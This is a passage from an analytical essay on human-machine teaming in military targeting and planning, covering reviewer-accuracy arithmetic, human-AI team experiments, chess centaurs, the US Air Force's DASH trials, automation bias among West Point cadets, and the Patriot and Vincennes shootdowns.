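| Finding mobile targets with a small staff | Minutes to hours | Close teaming |
| Reviewing fixed targets before a war | Weeks or months | Slower human work, with software as an option |

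Armies can move the edges of the middle band. If the work divided evenly, six times as many analysts would cut the unaided search from five hours to 50 minutes, and the brigade could then find the launcher without the software. Better sensors make *T* longer. A clumsy interface makes *q* longer, which can leave officers with no usable role in a decision when a better interface would have given them time for one.

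Better software weakens the other condition, that the machine would fail alone. If a program could tell a launcher from a grain truck and notice the family behind the barn as reliably as the analysts do, combat would no longer require the analysts. An army might still keep them because it wants a person to decide who dies. By the definitions used here, that is a design preference. It could be a very good one, but commanders who believed the analysts were slowing them down would press the army to remove them.

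## Do teams decide and adapt better than people or machines alone?

Whether analysts slow a brigade down or save it from mistakes depends partly on how often the machine they check is wrong. Reviewers fix some of the machine's errors but also overrule some of its correct answers. If the machine seldom errs, even careful reviewers can introduce more errors than they fix.

### When a reviewer helps

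Suppose the machine is right with probability *p*. The reviewer fixes a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *w* of its correct answers. The team is then right with probability

*p*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)*c*,

where the first term counts correct answers that survive the review and the second counts errors that the reviewer fixes. The team beats the machine if this total is greater than *p*. Subtracting *p* from both sides leaves (1 − *p*)*c* > *pw*, or

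*c*/*w* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

If the machine is right 90 percent of the time, a reviewer improves accuracy only if they are more than nine times as likely to fix an error as to spoil a correct answer. If the machine is right 97 percent of the time, they must be more than 32 times as likely. The table shows the results of 1,000 decisions with each machine for a reviewer who fixes half of all errors and spoils 2 percent of correct answers.

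| | *p* = 0.90 | *p* = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's correct answers | 900 | 970 |
| Errors the reviewer fixes | +50 | +15 |
| Correct answers the reviewer spoils | −18 | −19.4 |
| Team's correct answers | 932 | 965.6 |
| Ratio *c*/*w* needed | 9 | 32.3 |
| Reviewer's actual ratio | 25 | 25 |

The reviewer adds 32 correct decisions with the weaker machine and loses about four with the better one, though equally good at the job both times. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a review of chess research, describes the same asymmetry. As a machine's lead over people grows, people have fewer chances to improve its choices but can still make them worse.

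The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is wrong for most decisions to attack. Bombing a barn with a family inside, for example, is far worse than letting one rocket launcher escape. If leaving an error in place does *k* times as much harm as overturning a correct answer, the required ratio falls to *p*/(*k*(1 − *p*)). With *k* = 10, the ratio for the 97 percent machine drops to 3.2, and the reviewer in the table is well worth having. In missile defence, *k* could be below 1, which would raise the required ratio, because a reviewer who wrongly holds fire may lose the ship.

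A reviewer also can't fix a mistake they would have made themselves. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, show mathematically that if a person's errors and a machine's errors overlap too much, no way of combining their answers and confidence levels will beat the better of the two. Suppose each alone would be wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 percent of cases, so the reviewer could fix at most 90 percent of the machine's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 5.5 percent of cases, and the reviewer could fix at most 45 percent. The theory doesn't cover discussions in which person and machine reach an answer that neither started with, so close teaming might do better than it predicts.

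A machine's answers are much easier to review when it signals which ones are doubtful. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI systems that each answered correctly 66 percent of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more likely people using the AI were to score higher than either they or the AI did alone.

Suppose the 97 percent machine marks 200 of its 1,000 answers as doubtful, and 24 of its 30 errors are among them. For those 200 answers, the reviewer needs a ratio of only 7.3. By checking only those answers, the reviewer in the table would fix 12 errors and spoil about 3.5 correct answers, and the team would get roughly 978 right. People can therefore help more by reviewing only the doubtful answers, as long as the machine is not confidently wrong about the ones they skip.

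### What experiments have found

Ciancarini and Pareschi distinguish *augmentation*, in which a team does better than the person would alone, from *synergy*, in which it does better than either the person or the machine would alone. Augmentation is much more common.

The standard evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Teams performed 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) better than people working alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

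The averages combine very different cases. Teams beat both people and the AI by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but trailed the AI by 0.54 where it was better. Two tasks from a single experimental design show this difference. The AI was right 73 percent of the time in both. People identifying birds scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers.

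The reviewer formula implies that people fixed at least 63 percent of the AI's errors on the birds, raising accuracy from 73 to 90 percent. On the hotel reviews, it implies that they changed at least 5 percent of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, a hint that newer AI had closed the gap between teams and the better partner alone. But the gap reappeared in the October 2026 update, which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published as *AutoAnalysis* (2026). The update covers only generative AI and draws 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 and trailed the better partner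 by 0.35.

Fewer than one in ten of those results included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure is based on 171 comparisons. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two largely separate sets of studies found effects in the same direction.

The update also found more synergy where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This was only a correlation, but it fits the formula, because a person who works on a separate part has fewer chances to spoil what the machine does well. In most of the experiments behind the 2024 analysis, the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person had the last word, as happens when an officer approves a target.

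Some teams do outperform both people and machines working alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managing stock levels with a language model scored about 10 percent higher than the better of the two working alone. In all three arrangements, a conventional optimisation program also gave advice. The result is encouraging for military supply, which involves similar decisions, but it is weak evidence of how well teams would choose targets.

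### The chess record

Scharre's original argument for mixed teams relied on chess, which offers a much longer record than any military trial. Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which players consult programs during the game, in 1998. Freestyle tournaments, open to any mix of people and computers, ran from 2005 to 2008. *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes his recollection that two American amateurs with three computers won an early event against grandmasters and more powerful machines. He credits their skill at "coaching" the computers to look deeply into positions.

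*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that a mixed team of humans and computers won each of the eight main freestyle chess tournaments, even though programs could already beat the best humans. The teams' advantage is less clear in the quality of their moves. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later program to compare the teams' games with games between computers from the same years. The teams matched the later program's choices more often and had 42 of the 50 best performances on that measure, but their errors were slightly larger on average. Some of the computers had more time per move, which makes the comparison a little unfair to the teams.

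Shoresh and Loewenstein then simulated such teams to see where the advantage came from. One partner, Maia, was a program trained to play like a person, and the other, Leela, had learned only by playing against itself. Whenever they disagreed, a third program chose between their moves. With a win counted as 1 and a draw as a half, Maia averaged 0.40 alone and Leela 0.35. The team averaged 0.50 when a strong chess engine made the choice, and 0.54 when the choice was made by a program that had started with no knowledge of chess and learned which partner's move to choose in which positions.

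Synergy disappeared as Leela became much stronger than Maia. Maia still offered useful moves, and a program that could look ahead at how each game would unfold found enough of them to beat Leela's score. Neither of the realistic managers could identify those moves. A commander with a strong planning tool and a weaker staff would have the same difficulty.

Human players went through this change in correspondence chess, where they may use any program and have days to think. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes it in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. In 2017 Edwards could still win with an idea that programs had missed. Then engines based on neural networks arrived, and within about two years almost all such chances were gone. Edwards took the title with two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. The 34th final began in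 December 2024. By August 2026, 54 percent of its games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws" (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

The players may still contribute something despite the draws. If perfect chess leads to a draw, the results wouldn't reveal whether a person occasionally saved an engine from a blunder. Ciancarini and Pareschi also cite evidence that the human contribution shifted to choosing, configuring and tuning the programs. People may stay useful for longer in war, which has no fixed rules and where neither side has complete information. But chess shows how quickly a real human advantage can disappear when the machine improves.

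### The Air Force's planning trials

The best-known military results come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of trials in Las Vegas. Developers build planning tools alongside the officers who test them. The Air Force held three of these trials in 2025.

Of the three, only DASH 1, held in April, has published figures for people working with the tools. American and Canadian staff ran a combat scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. With AI, they made decisions seven times as fast and produced three times as many valid solutions, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Officials said the machines and the humans made errors at about the same rate. The run with AI always came second, so practice may explain some of the improvement,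 though it is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain in speed.

Six companies and one military team built tools for DASH 2, a summer experiment in choosing the best available weapon for each target. According to the official results in Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an Air Force public affairs article, the machines answered in less than ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as human teams, and were about as accurate.

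A few days later, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave reporters a more cautious account. He said the software had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three, but not all of the software's plans would have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes his example of proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a cloudy day. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) notes that subtle errors like this are harder for a person to catch than absurd ones.

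The two accounts are compatible, because "on par with human performance" is not a high standard if the humans were also making mistakes. Henley reports that one algorithm's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time. Henley's claim that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 percent may well be true, but it is a projection. The general blamed the two-week development time for the missing checks.

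### DASH 3 and the 2026 trials

DASH 3, in September 2025, produced the figures that supporters of military AI are most likely to quote. American, Canadian and British staff drew up courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. They took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. The machines took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best system's plans were viable, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

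These figures compare machines with people. To show whether a team is better than either, the Air Force would also need to publish the share of the 97 percent system's plans that were viable after officers reviewed them. By the reviewer formula, their review would lower that share unless they were more than 32 times as likely to fix a bad plan as to spoil a good one. Staff whose own plans were viable only 48 percent of the time might not manage that, although checking a plan is often easier than writing one.

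The 97 percent is also the best score among several systems, while the 48 percent describes human performance generally. The best human crew would presumably have beaten 48 percent, and the best system may have been partly lucky. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so people added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. This is a significant gap, given the trouble with clouds in DASH 2.

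Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the programme, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately put the staff under stress and given them unfamiliar problems, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which the best software retained but people forgot under pressure. The company behind the 97 percent system had reformatted all the data beforehand so its program could read it. Drawing up courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan a force can carry out, and Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for real use.

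A viability score would also miss any improvements people make to a plan that already works. One officer described some of the machines' plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave the staff a foundation to build on. If that is typical, such improvements may be people's main contribution.

The Air Force held a larger trial, MASH, in 2026. It linked tools for proposing what to do about a target, matching weapons to it, and drawing up courses of action. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, a captain recalls that the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, but with the tool completed five or six in about the same time. Plan quality reportedly rose in the second week, but the article gives no viability rates, and the team had a week's practice by then.

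Another DASH in July 2026 had a better design. Staff ran scenarios without the companies' tools and then with them, while software measured each run, as Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. The article gives no performance figures, so there is still no public military result that compares people, machines and teams on the same task.

### Adapting when conditions change

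A team's adaptability is how much of its performance it keeps when conditions change in a way it did not prepare for, and how quickly it recovers the rest. Suppose 90 percent of one staff's plans normally work, but this drops to 40 percent when the enemy changes its jamming, and the staff needs two days to recover. Another staff's success rate drops from 80 to 70 percent and recovers by evening. The second staff is more adaptable, even though the first does better under normal conditions. Planning speed alone doesn't measure adaptability, since a tool can quickly produce plans that are already obsolete.

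Having more options helps a team adapt. In Ohlund's example, a bomber could approach its target by several routes, each with its own risks and needs for refuelling, jamming and intelligence. A machine can work out all the routes in advance, so the staff has alternatives ready when one becomes impossible.

But the alternatives need to fail for different reasons. Ten routes that all depend on one tanker aircraft are useless if the enemy shoots the tanker down. Having too many options can also make them impractical to review. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each would need five hours to read the options for a single problem, so five plans with different weak points would be more useful.

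*Adjustable autonomy* lets the team give software more authority when things are going well and take it back when they aren't. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, built a mathematical model of this. In it, the rate at which the software gains authority is

0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared understanding − 0.25 × uncertainty.

In the example, the team must judge whether the expected harm to civilians from a cyber-attack on air defences in a coastal city is excessive. Trust starts at 0.40, shared understanding at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35. The terms for shared understanding and uncertainty cancel out, so the software's authority initially rises at a rate of 0.18 because of trust alone.

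For 30 simulated minutes, a person and a program learn from each other, and the balance between military advantage and civilian harm stays slightly positive. Then, with uncertainty still high, trust collapses too fast for the controls to reduce the software's authority smoothly. The team withdraws it abruptly, and the military advantage disappears while the risk to civilians stays high. No people took part, and Maathuis and Cools chose the numbers themselves, so the simulation doesn't show that real teams behave this way. It does give researchers a reason to test whether taking control back from software is itself risky, and whether this tends to happen when people are busiest.

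In *co-learning*, the person and the program each improve by working with the other. The brigade's analyst taught the program to recognise grain trucks and learned to distrust one vehicle outline. People can learn a lot even from a machine far better than they are. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which researchers extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four elite grandmasters, who then played better without the program's help.

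But learning about each other does not guarantee better results. Maathuis and Cools cite a trial of simulated search and rescue in which co-learning improved people's understanding of their robot partner but did not necessarily improve the team's performance. The program's knowledge also goes out of date as the enemy and the terrain change, so corrections have to arrive faster than it decays.

### Lost skills, decoys and shared software

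People who leave a task to software may get worse at it. Wilcox and Metcalf warn that officers who grow comfortable with AI will lose some of their ability to think critically and creatively, but they have no measurements of this. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the experiments they pooled do not establish how AI affects learning or skill retention.

Even a modest loss could matter. If the reviewer in the earlier table came to fix only 15 percent of errors instead of half, the ratio *c*/*w* would fall from 25 to 7.5, which is too low to help even the 90 percent machine. The staff would also do worse when a cyber-attack or power failure left them without the software. An army could track both problems by having its staff plan without AI every month and comparing the results over time.

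The evidence is mixed on whether people improve a team's decisions in unfamiliar conditions. In DASH 3, people struggled with unfamiliar problems, while the best machine coped well. But the briefing documents contained everything the machine needed, which is rarely true of a real surprise. Images or cases unlike the AI's training data are a harder test. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study that used such material in three difficult tasks and found that teams did no better than the AI alone. That study is old, and its participants were not officers working in their own field, but its result is a reason to test the assumption that people help in unfamiliar conditions before relying on it.

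An enemy can also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. In 1985 Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and got into trouble against one of them. He escaped by offering a sacrifice that the machine should have refused, as he recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010). An opponent who knows how a targeting program scores vehicles can similarly bait it with decoys that have the right outline and heat.

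This possibility strengthens the case for a reviewer who looks unnecessary in normal conditions. With the 97 percent machine, the reviewer who fixes half of all errors lowers the team's accuracy by 0.44 percentage points. If decoys cut the machine's accuracy to 70 percent, the same reviewer raises the team's accuracy by 13.6 points. Review therefore improves average accuracy if decoys have this effect in more than about 3 percent of decisions. If the decoys also fool the reviewer, who then fixes only 10 percent of errors, that threshold rises to about 22 percent. A reviewer therefore protects the team better if they have another source of information, such as a second sensor or a scout on the ground.

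A deception can fool more headquarters at once when they all use the same model. Suppose five headquarters use five independent models, and a new decoy has a 10 percent chance of fooling each one. It will fool all five about once in 100,000 attempts. If they share one model, it will fool all five 10 percent of the time. The average number of mistakes is the same, but an army can recover much more easily when one headquarters is fooled than when all five are. Using several suppliers only partly solves this, because their models may have been trained on similar data and make similar errors.

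One advantage of a shared program for adaptation is that a correction made in one headquarters can reach all the others the same day. With the modular software in the MASH trial, the Air Force could run competing tools side by side or use the competition to pick one for everybody.

War games offer a little direct evidence of how AI affects adaptation. In the Army War College game with the flawed machine-made plan, the players were slow to see the problem, and Wilcox and Metcalf blame anchoring. They think the team nearly lost because of the delay. A single game can't show whether officers without AI would have noticed sooner.

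In the college's exercise about a Chinese cyber-attack, students and software both overlooked Taiwan. More encouragingly, the students' final proposal was much less aggressive than the software's first recommendation, so they had not simply adopted it. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to think a problem through before they consult the software, and to use their own training to practise making the models fail so that they can recognise failure.

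## Can people catch the machine's mistakes?

A reviewer is worth having only if they catch enough of the machine's errors. Reviewers can fail by trusting the machine too much and following it when it is wrong (automation bias), or by trusting it too little and rejecting its advice when it is right (algorithm aversion).

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe two forms of automation bias. An analyst makes an *error of commission* by approving a strike on a grain truck because the software labels it a launcher, and an *error of omission* by never looking at a real launcher because the software didn't mark it. Their example of omission is the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who was watching a film, had ignored several alerts to keep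 hands on the wheel.

Aversion gets less attention, perhaps because people tend to blame harmful acts more than harmful failures to act. But a crew that dismisses a correct missile warning can lose its ship.

### Why rare errors are hard to notice

As software becomes more accurate, its remaining errors can become harder to catch. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. One likely reason is that they get less practice at catching errors. An analyst who checks 50 recommendations a day will see an average of five errors a day if the machine is right 90 percent of the time, but only one every 20 working days if it is right 99.9 percent of the time. With the more accurate machine, checking each recommendation carefully will seem like wasted effort by the third week.

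Some of this deference is sensible. Suppose an analyst reads pictures correctly 90 percent of the time and disagrees with the machine about one of them. If the machine is also right 90 percent of the time, the two are equally likely to be wrong. If the machine is right 99 percent of the time, and its errors are independent of the analyst's, it is wrong in only one disagreement in twelve. An analyst who always defers to it will get the right answer in the other eleven, but will let through every error the machine makes.

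A more accurate machine may still reduce total errors even if people catch a smaller share of its mistakes. If a machine is 90 percent accurate and its reviewer catches half its errors, five mistakes remain in 100 decisions, while a 99 percent accurate machine with no effective review leaves one. Calibrated trust therefore requires people to defer in ordinary cases and recognise the unusual ones in which the machine's good record doesn't apply, but not to catch every error.

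### An experiment in nine countries

Much of the direct evidence on a military task comes from one experiment, which researchers ran twice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave it to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was their own country's or an enemy's from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail.

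Participants did five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with some features hidden and a limit of ten or seven seconds each. In eight rounds out of nine, on average, a teammate gave an opinion after the participant answered, and the participant could then change the answer. The survey randomly described this teammate as a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. It also randomized whether the advice was right.

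Horowitz and Kahn mainly measured how often people switched their answers. With other factors held constant, people with the least background in AI switched after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among those with somewhat more background, then fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding. People who were better at the task also switched less often. Those who got every practice round right switched about 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

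Switching answers is a poor measure of bias, because users should change a wrong answer after good advice. How often a switch leads to the right answer is more useful. Among people who did badly in practice, those with little AI background were right only about half the time after switching, no better than chance, while those with the most background were right nearly 70 percent of the time.

### The West Point cadets

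In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed the test for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, because a hidden feature in the harder rounds could make the advice impossible to check. The two middle rows below show the published results. The last row is an estimate that assumes the advice was wrong in half the trials.

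| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after right advice ("aversion") | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice | about 8% | about 18% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 percent look low partly because they are shares of all these trials, including the roughly half with right advice, in which nobody could make this error. Kahn and colleagues also estimated the rates using only trials with wrong advice, adjusting for sex, age, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes toward AI. In those estimates, cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent. By either measure, cadets made this error less than half as often as civilians.

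The aversion figures are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from wrong advice does not make them more willing to accept right advice. But the trial totals suggest that the "aversion" count includes cases where the advice matched a person's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should be about 524 easier trials with AI advice, and the paper reports 516. The same calculation for civilians gives 1,560, close to the paper's 1,592. Both totals would be much smaller if they included only trials where the advice contradicted the first answer. A cadet who correctly answered "enemy", received the same answer from the algorithm and kept it would therefore count as averse to algorithms.

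A rough correction gives a different result. If the advice was right in half of the cadets' 516 trials, the cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those 258. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right. If their first answers here were as accurate, about 199 of the 258 needed no correction, and the cadets rejected useful advice in about 30 of the other 59, or half the time. Civilians got only 52 percent right in practice, and the same calculation suggests that they rejected useful advice about 80 percent of the time. The cadets' figure could easily be 20 percentage points too high or too low, because it depends on small numbers and on practice scores. But it suggests that cadets may be better than civilians at accepting right advice, as well as at rejecting wrong advice.

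### What the experiment leaves open

The machine in the experiment gave wrong advice about half the time, even when the survey described it as extensively tested. The low error rate among cadets is therefore weak evidence of whether they would notice a mistake by a machine that was wrong only once in a thousand times.

Participants also committed to an answer before they saw the advice. In a headquarters, the analyst often sees the machine's label first, and it can anchor their judgement. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat report that people accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time even when these are demonstrably wrong. They take that range from other research and don't describe the tasks, so it is hard to compare with the cadets' 8 percent. But the order in which people see the evidence could explain some of the difference.

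Kahn and colleagues could not test errors of omission, because participants had no chance to act when no advice arrived. The task was also much simpler than choosing a target, the participants were students, and nobody's life depended on the answer. The surveys took place three years apart, and chatbots became common in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that this hardly affects the comparison because the task didn't change, but the civilians' attitudes to advice from an AI may well have changed.

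It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their statistical model gives little support for the role of AI exposure, because AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice after they controlled for attending West Point. The cadets may have been more careful. West Point selects its students, and civilians who were close to guessing had more reason to follow a teammate's advice. Adjusting for practice scores didn't remove the gap, but five practice rounds are only a crude measure of skill.

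Kahn and colleagues say their study provides the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They name sergeants and mid-career officers among the groups to test next. Lushenko surveyed more experienced people, war college officers, but did not test whether they catch errors.

### Patriot in 2003

Accidents provide evidence about how trained crews perform under real pressure. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage.

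One of the aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had mistaken it for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and had fired under its self-defence rules. The Tornado carried equipment that should have identified it as friendly. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that this equipment had probably lost power, although it seemed to the crew to be working.

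The official accounts differ in emphasis. US Central Command blamed the Tornado's equipment for the misidentification and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry also named Patriot's classification criteria, firing doctrine and crew training, according to the Aviation Safety Network. It listed the battery's "autonomous" operation as another factor, meaning that the battery was working without its usual links to other units.

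The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that training had taught operators to trust the software. That approach makes sense in a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the war. Suppose the software correctly identified 99 percent of enemy missiles and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. In a raid with 200 missiles and 100 friendly flights, only about one alert in 20,000 would be false. With nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights, nearly a third of the alerts would be false. An operator who learned to trust the alerts during heavy raids would trust them far too much when missiles were rare, even though the software's error rates hadn't changed.

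Excessive trust is only part of the explanation. A more sceptical crew might have held its fire, but it would have had little evidence to support its doubts. The Tornado sent no friendly signal, and the Defense Science Board found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with poor links to other radars and sometimes to its own headquarters. The Board recommended more operator control, better identification equipment and a clearer shared picture of the sky. Without the last two, an operator who slowed the system down would mostly be guessing.

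### The USS Vincennes in 1988

The US Navy left more of the decision to crews with Aegis, its shipboard system for tracking targets and guiding missiles. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport with both military and civilian traffic. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot down the Airbus, which was carrying some 290 people.

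The ship's crew who shot down an Iran Air flight believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's accounts with the ship's data tapes.

| | What crew members reported or recalled | What the ship's system recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | A code linked to Iranian F-14s | Only a code of a type that any aircraft can send |
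| Altitude near the time of firing | About 7,800 feet and falling | More than 12,000 feet and rising |
| Speed | About 445 knots | About 380 knots |

The misidentification probably began with a real signal. As the aircraft left Bandar Abbas, an operator aimed an identification-code reader at it. The device did not follow the aircraft automatically, so it stayed aimed near the airport for almost 90 seconds and may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced a possible F-14, and most of the team accepted it. One officer stood up and called out "possible" commercial aircraft, which the captain acknowledged by raising a hand.

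The altitude error is more puzzling. In the last minute, a sailor repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, although the sailor's own screen would have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested that the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress distorts new information to fit what they already believe. The captain's air-defence adviser passed on the report without checking the screen in front of them. The captain was busy with the gunboats and was looking at a large display that could not show altitude.

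Kahn and colleagues instead use the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The US Department of Defense inquiry contradicts this. In a review attached to the report, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The crew therefore had no such machine identification to reject, though they did misread or ignore accurate data.

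The idea that the crew relied too little on the machine is still partly true. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that the captain might not have fired if Aegis data had been his only information. Crowe thought the altitude error was unlikely to have settled the decision, but General George Crist of Central Command thought the last false report "may have been pivotal". The American military was investigating itself and recommended no punishment, so its judgement that the captain acted prudently deserves some caution. Its finding that the Aegis data were correct is more convincing, because it reflects badly on the crew.

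### Which remedies are likely to work

Training, the most obvious remedy, can increase misplaced trust as well as reduce it, as Patriot shows. The nine-country results suggest that a short introduction to AI could backfire if it gives officers just enough knowledge to feel confident. That is only a correlation, but it is a reason to test a course by how many errors people catch afterwards rather than how much they know.

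Practice with realistic failures is more promising. After the Vincennes disaster, Fogarty suggested that live missile exercises include drones flying like airliners close to simulated enemy targets. If a headquarters planted known errors to test its reviewers, the reviewers would also encounter errors more often. With one planted error a day, the analyst who meets one real error every 20 working days would meet 21 errors in that time. The headquarters would need a reliable way to block strikes on the planted targets.

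Telling people how reliable the software is can also help, if the information is accurate. According to the text of the West Point paper, cadets switched after 8.5 percent of advice from a source described as well tested and 4.6 percent from one described as still in testing. For civilians the rates were almost the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. (The paper's tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact figures.) The source described as well tested was no more accurate in this experiment, so the cadets were trusting a meaningless label, although Kahn and colleagues take their response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. A supplier's claim about testing could mislead officers in the same way.

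A single accuracy figure can also mislead operators, because a system's reliability depends on conditions. In the Patriot example, operators would have needed to know what share of alerts were real when the sky was full of friendly aircraft. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can also increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. According to the same review, the most effective designs encourage people to verify the output themselves.

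A second reviewer can help too, but, as with the C-RAM gun and its operator, only if the two checks fail independently. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30 percent of the machine's errors. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 9 percent of the errors. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and goes along with it half the time, that share rises to 19.5 percent. Something like this may have happened on the Vincennes. Three other crew members supported the report that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently.

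The captain of another American ship, the USS Sides, about 18 miles away, saw the same aircraft at about 11,000 feet and correctly judged that it was not a threat. Two people on board the Sides recalled identifying it as a flight carrying pilgrims and telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing them. The Vincennes had taken command of the Sides only minutes earlier, but the captain's assessment never affected the decision to fire. For an independent assessment to prevent a mistaken attack, there must be a way for it to stop or delay the shot.

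Asking people to decide before they see the machine's advice is an easy way to get an independent opinion, and it probably contributed to the low rates of automation bias in the West Point experiment. But people may then stick to their first answer even when the machine's advice is good, and the high estimated rate of refusal among civilians is consistent with that. A headquarters could reduce this problem by treating a disagreement as a reason to look again, perhaps with another sensor, so that neither the person's answer nor the machine's is accepted automatically. If there are too many images for analysts to judge every one before seeing the advice, they could do so for a random tenth.

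None of this helps with a launcher that the software never shows anyone. To catch these errors of omission, analysts need to check some of the images the software discarded. If it rejects 10,000 images and 50 of them contain a launcher, a random check of 100 has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one, while a check of 500 has about a 92 percent chance. At 20 seconds an image, the larger check would take one analyst just under three hours. It would still miss most of the 50 launchers, but if it found even one, the headquarters would know that the software was missing launchers.

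## What AI-assisted targeting has done in war

Wars provide more realistic evidence than experiments about how people use a machine's advice, but the evidence is harder to interpret. Armies rarely disclose which strikes relied on AI, and they have sometimes loosened their rules at about the time they introduced AI.

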